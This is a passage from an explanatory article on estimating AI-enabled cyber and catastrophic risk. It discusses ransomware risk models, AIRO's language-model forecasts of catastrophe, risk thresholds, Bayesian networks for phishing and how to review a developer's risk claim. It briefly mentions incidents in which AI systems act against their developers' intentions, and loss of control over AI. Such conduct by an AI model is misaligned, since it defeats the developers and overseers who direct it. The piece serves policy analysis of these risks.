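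Even a clear increase wouldn't show which of the pilot's two groups was right. For a criminal group that uses the model, group A's average for the hardest task implies 2.9 times as many successful attacks, and group B's implies 1.5 times as many. The total would rise by about half if all criminals used the model and group B was right, or if only 28% used it and group A was right. To tell which group was right, an analyst would have to know what share of attackers use AI.

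One of the pilot's participants reasoned this way about the easiest exercise. The participant pointed out that existing models could solve it, so a substantial uplift might have had some visible effect in the real world. The argument is sound in principle, but it works only if somebody would have noticed the effect, which is doubtful because records of attacks are patchy.

Recent incidents don't fill the gap. AI-assisted attacks have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, the Jakarta Post reports. Engadget identifies the British department as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. These attacks did harm, but the pilot's experts were asked about criminals attacking a large American company. The term "AI-assisted" can also mean anything from a translated email to an attack that a model ran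 by itself.

The experts were asked about a model that can solve tasks no harder than Frog WAF, and today's best models can do much more than that. If criminals using Mythos Preview succeeded in 80% of attempts, the experts' estimate of 40% to 65% could still be right for the weaker model. Models improved so fast that the best ones were near that weaker level only briefly, which left little time to collect data on models at that level.

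A better test would be to record forecasts before the model arrives. Haigh expects downloadable models to match GPT-6 Astra during 2027, so analysts could write down now how they expect ransomware attacks to change in the year after that. Investigators would need to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, note the step at which each failed attempt stopped, and look for signs that the attackers used AI. If attackers got much better at running their malware but no better at getting into networks, that would be evidence about particular steps, which a rise in total damage can't provide.

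### Forecasting catastrophe directly

Some forecasters directly estimate the probability of a disaster by a given date, without forecasting the steps that lead to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a set of such forecasts made by language models and published on a dashboard called AIRO. The dashboard reports the median forecast of four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

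A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. AIRO's figures date from 10 September 2026. The institute had asked its panel of human experts similar questions in May and June.

| Event | Forecaster | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause | AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
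| Catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause | Expert panel | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Expert panel | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The two sets of forecasts disagree mainly about AI. Subtracting the AI figures for 2050 from those for any cause leaves about 2.5% for all other causes in AIRO's forecasts and about 2.2% in the experts', though subtracting medians is only a rough guide. The language models' answers for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% for Opus 5, which is lower than the human panel's figure, to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

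AIRO also splits the forecast in two, much like the table at the start of this section. Language models first predict the best score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their median for March 2027 is 176. When each model then assumes that the score will be at its own 75th percentile, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This shows how the models connect capability with harm, but not why, because they don't have to specify an attack or which step becomes easier.

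Direct forecasts can include factors that a list of steps leaves out, but they are hard to check. If no catastrophe happens in the next 12 months, that will fit AIRO's forecast of 0.01% only slightly better than a forecast of 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute bases its trust in the models partly on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, on which a model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Good scores on that test are evidence that a model can forecast events whose outcomes are soon known, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast an unprecedented disaster in 2050.

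AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to test, because such events should happen more often. They cover epidemics caused by people, cyber incidents and cases in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. The institute measures the severity of these incidents by their combined harm and sets a threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which it counts as equal. Incidents could therefore pass the threshold with fewer than 100,000 deaths. In dollars, the threshold is more than 2,000 times the $102 million a year that SaferAI's baseline gives for ransomware against small companies, so a low chance of reaching it is almost no evidence about that kind of crime.

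Identical percentages can describe very different risks. The expert panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. In the earlier survey on biological risk, experts also answered 0.3%, but for the chance in a single year that people cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, with or without AI. The matching figures don't show that the experts agree, because the death tolls they were asked about differ by a factor of more than 8,000.

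*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) takes another approach, the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. The paper, published in October 2026, ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

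Predictions about how an attack will happen can't be converted into a probability that it will happen by 2030, or vice versa. Such predictions can be more useful than the probability to someone trying to prevent the attack, because they identify particular mistakes. But they can be tested only after an attack, and the same attack will test all nine. If the attackers used a widely available model, for example, several predictions about developers and distributors could come true together, and counting them as separate successes would exaggerate how much the forecast got right. A prediction that most people would have made anyway also deserves little credit. To judge the nine fairly, somebody would have to ask other experts now how likely they think each one is.

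## Using the estimates in decisions

A company that is choosing between two defences against ransomware only needs to know which one would prevent more damage. A regulator who wants to cap the damage from a new AI model needs an amount in dollars, which is much harder to estimate. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers from its cyberattack models for decisions at this stage, but some decisions don't need exact numbers:

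| Decision | What it needs | Does the present evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where to add safeguards | A ranking of the options | Often |
| Which test to build next | A ranking of the uncertainties | Yes, roughly |
| Whether to release a model | A ratio to the damage attackers can already do, or an absolute figure if safeguards are expensive | The direction, but not a precise ratio |
| Where a regulator sets a limit | An absolute figure that is unlikely to be too low | No |

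### Rankings, ratios and totals

Suppose a small company can afford only one of two measures. Faster repairs would cut a ransomware group's chance of getting in from 60% to 40%, and barriers inside the network would cut its chance of spreading from 65% to 50%. SaferAI's model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so faster repairs reduce the expected damage by 33% and barriers reduce it by 23%. These percentages are the same whether 10 or 40 groups attack such companies, although the damage in dollars would be four times as high with 40. An error that affects only one option can still reverse the ranking. For example, if AI helps the group find new ways in faster than the company can close them, the barriers may be the better choice.

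Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that two risk models can disagree widely about annual damage and still be useful if they rank the available measures in the same order. They think rough estimates of direction may be enough to rank the measures, but setting a limit may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds.

To choose the next test, an analyst can look for the widest ranges. In SaferAI's baseline for the small company, the number of ransomware groups ranges from 1 to 40, but narrowing that range requires research on criminals, not tests of AI models. Among the steps of the attack, the widest range is for the chance that a group gets its malware to run, which is 20% to 90%, a factor of 4.5. A test of whether a model can get malware past security software would address that uncertainty. If the analyst chooses wrong, the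 worst outcome is a test that turns out not to matter much.

Developers can also make some release decisions with uncertain estimates. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of the extra damage from a model, and experts disagree about whether that damage would be $50 million or $200 million a year. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, it is worth having in either case. If it costs $60 million, the developer has to know which experts are right. The two groups of experts in SaferAI's pilot study disagreed roughly this widely.

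To apply a limit on harm, a regulator needs an estimate of the total harm from all the ways a model could cause it. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may produce only lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible attacks. The regulator can act on a lower bound that is above the limit, but one below the limit doesn't show that the model is safe. The estimates may not even be lower bounds, because overestimating the number of criminals makes the total too high, and nobody knows whether that error is larger than the one from leaving out scenarios.

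### Why aviation can set a limit

A risk threshold is a level of risk that a regulator or company has decided not to accept. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single plane would have to fly nonstop for 114,155 years to reach a billion hours.

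Nobody could check this limit just by observing planes in flight, because a regulator would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. Engineers can instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure by, for example, running a pump on a test bench until it breaks. The next pump of the same type will behave in much the same way.

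Security analysts have no equivalent of the test bench. A firewall that stopped last year's attackers may not stop next year's, because attackers look for whatever still works. Companies' defences also don't fail independently, since a flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of companies on the same day. Most failed attacks go unrecorded, so analysts have no good count of exposure comparable to flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on harm that analysts can link directly to AI systems.

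Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees. These guarantees are requirements that must hold in every specified case. They want AI to use the same combination but think current models are too opaque for strong guarantees, because developers train them on data instead of designing each part. In one arrangement they propose, developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the result, and regulators would compare the result with limits set in advance.

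Someone would still have to choose the limits. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, covers risks that could contribute to events causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. The law specifies how large an event has to be, but not how likely. In SaferAI's baseline, ransomware against small companies causes about $102 million of damage a year in 128 attacks. A model could multiply that total by ten, to more than $1 billion a year, without any single attack coming close to the law's damage threshold.

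### Company thresholds and a network for phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the thresholds that AI companies had set for hacking. It found that most describe what a model can do. Amazon's, for example, refers to a model that would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.

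The review criticises these thresholds for focusing on spectacular new attacks, which could lead companies to overlook gradual improvements in common ones. It also objects that the thresholds treat risk as yes-or-no and rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Many compare a new model with existing AI instead of with no AI, so companies may accept more and more risk over time. The thresholds also often don't specify whether the user is a beginner or an expert.

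A few companies had used numbers in their thresholds. Magic, an AI developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert's costs for certain attacks. Meta's threshold refers to flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubled hackers' productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Such figures are easier to check than the word "significant", but they measure the attacker's effort and expense rather than the victims' losses.

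Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to connect AI abilities with harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its possible states, given the states of the variables that point to it. When an analyst enters new evidence about one variable, a program recalculates the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues give a phishing example in which the variables include the AI's command of language and the company's e-mail filter, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious e-mail.

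They cite an experiment in which fully automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. A small calculation with these two rates, and otherwise invented numbers, shows how a network uses new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model writes as well as the experts. The expected click rate is then 25%:

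0.30 × 54% + 0.70 × 12% ≈ 25%

The model then passes a writing test that 80% of expert-level models pass and 20% of weaker ones pass. The chance that it writes at expert level rises to 63%, and the expected click rate to 39%:

0.30 × 0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 63%

The result depends heavily on the 80% and the 20%, which express how much the test reveals about real attacks. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into such probabilities. A network combines these guesses, but somebody still has to make them. Larger networks need many more guesses. For example, a variable with five others pointing to it, each with three possible states, needs a table with 243 rows. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing a filter and attackers that adapt to each other.

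The network in the phishing example is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive threshold. Their sample threshold includes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which is about as vague as the wording they criticise. They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation (calculating a result many times with randomly drawn inputs), partly because simulation typically needs historical data. But a simulation can take its inputs from experts' estimates instead, so a lack of data is not a strong reason to choose one method over the other.

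### What the EU and the industry ask for

For the most advanced models, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks and estimate their size. These risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. According to the workshop paper, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and experts don't agree on which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore use very different methods and both claim to comply.

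The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published recommendations based on discussions among its members. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to describe attacks step by step, state their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, identify the steps where AI would help most, and update this work as new information comes in. It also advises them to estimate the impact of each scenario, but its core recommendations don't mention probability. It says only that companies should "consider" linking scenarios to test results.

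The Forum also suggests starting with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure, while SaferAI favoured common attacks. A company that followed the Forum's advice might never model ransomware against a small business, even if most of the damage from AI came from many small attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds measure risk directly but considers them hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Its members mostly use capability thresholds, which usually concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or to carry out whole attacks without human help. The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, and that it is unclear what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

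### The dispute over false precision

Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage fits almost any outcome. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses don't visibly rise, its makers know they have to review it. Jackson and colleagues also want numerical thresholds, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one.

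Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed risk models. They worried that more detail could create "a false sense of accuracy", because the results depend on many assumptions with little evidence behind them. They saw more promise in combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray co-wrote both the workshop paper and the method paper. The two papers differ more on how detailed a risk model should be than on whether to use numbers.

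Outcomes can show that a forecast of a tenfold increase was wrong, but probably not a forecast of a 40% increase. A change as large as the fall in LockBit's ransoms after the police action could easily hide a 40% effect from AI. Smaller errors are more likely to be found when another expert objects to an input, as SaferAI's reviewer did with the three falsified probabilities. This works only if the developer publishes the inputs, because a single figure without them is no easier to correct than a forecast that harm will increase "significantly".

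Jackson and colleagues think probability distributions prevent the false precision of single numbers. They help less when experts split into two groups, as happened in SaferAI's pilot study, because then a smooth range around the average can be as misleading as a single number.

### Checking a risk model without outcomes

Forecasters of AI catastrophes can't check their forecasts against past events, as insurers can with models of flood damage, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the forecasts are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues don't solve this problem in their workshop paper, but they describe some partial checks.

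Analysts can vary one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If a large error in an input hardly affects the result, they don't need to measure that input precisely. They can also calculate each input's Shapley value, which is its share of the result, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. If different experts' estimates lead to the same ranking of inputs by importance, the risk model is at least coherent. It could still be wrong, for example because all the experts overlooked the same defence.

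An uplift study can test part of a risk model by measuring how much an AI model helps with one step of an attack, such as running malware. Researchers can do this without waiting for attacks to happen. This is the most convincing of the partial checks because it compares an estimate with a measurement rather than with another estimate.

The workshop paper also recommends using several risk models and possibly averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters weight each model by the accuracy of its past predictions, and models of AI risk have no such record. Comparing several models is still worthwhile, mainly because differences between their results show which assumptions matter.

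### Reviewing a claim of a 40% increase

Suppose a developer announces that "this model raises expected ransomware losses by 40%". In the supporting document, the developer uses SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against a small company and estimates that attackers will make 12% more attempts and that their chance of success will rise by a quarter, from 6.4% to 8%. Multiplied together, these increases give the 40% (1.12 × 1.25 = 1.40). The figures about the new model and the answers below are all invented.

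A reviewer should first ask which losses the developer means. If attacks on small companies account for a tenth of all ransomware losses, and the developer has estimated the increase only for those attacks, the document supports only a 4% increase in total losses. The claim then fails unless the developer restricts it to small companies.

The baseline could also invalidate it. If the developer compared the new model with a world without AI, the estimate includes the effect of older models. If models that anyone can download already raise losses by 30%, the new model adds less than 8%.

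The developer also has to name the indicator, which is the test result that the higher estimated chance of success is based on. If an older model reached the same capability level, SaferAI's method gives both models the same estimate, so the developer can't use the result to show that the new model increases the risk. If the new model has reached the top of the benchmark, 40% may be far too low, because the experts gave that estimate for a weaker model.

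Next, the reviewer should read the experts' individual answers. Estimates of 5%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 90% average 40%, but none of these experts expects an increase close to 40%. The average also can't be presented as the view of five experts if the "experts" were personas of a single language model, which amount to one opinion. The workshop paper adds that language models used as estimators may be built the same way as the systems they assess, which could bias the results.

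Dependence between steps is easier to miss. Twelve probabilities form 66 pairs that could be related, but most current risk models treat them all as independent. Suppose the increase in the chance of success comes from raising the probability of each of five steps by about 4.6%. If the experts gave the same reason every time, that the model helps malware hide from security software, they may have counted one benefit five times. Counting it once gives an overall increase of 17%, including the effect of the extra attempts.

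The reviewer should then ask who has access. If the estimate assumes every group can use the model freely, but safeguards keep out nine in ten, losses rise by about 4%. A developer that lets anyone download the model can't object to a high estimate on these grounds.

If the range ran from a 10% fall to a 150% rise, the claim would fail, because the evidence wouldn't show that losses go up. The reviewer should also check how the developer calculated the range. The claim assumes the same number of groups with and without the model, so uncertainty about that number cancels out of the percentage. If the developer ran a Monte Carlo simulation and drew the number of groups separately for each case, the range is much too wide, and the claim might fail only because of a calculation error.

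Finally, the estimate can go out of date. Workshop participants generally agreed that a change in the evidence should trigger an update, even if no scheduled review is due. Triggers could include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results or the failure of an important assumption. If one of these has occurred since the experts answered, the 40% is out of date. The claim also has to cover a stated period, or nobody can check it. An acceptable version might read: "If ransomware groups can use this model without restrictions, we expect their damage to small companies over the next 12 months to be 10% to 90% higher than with the models they already have."
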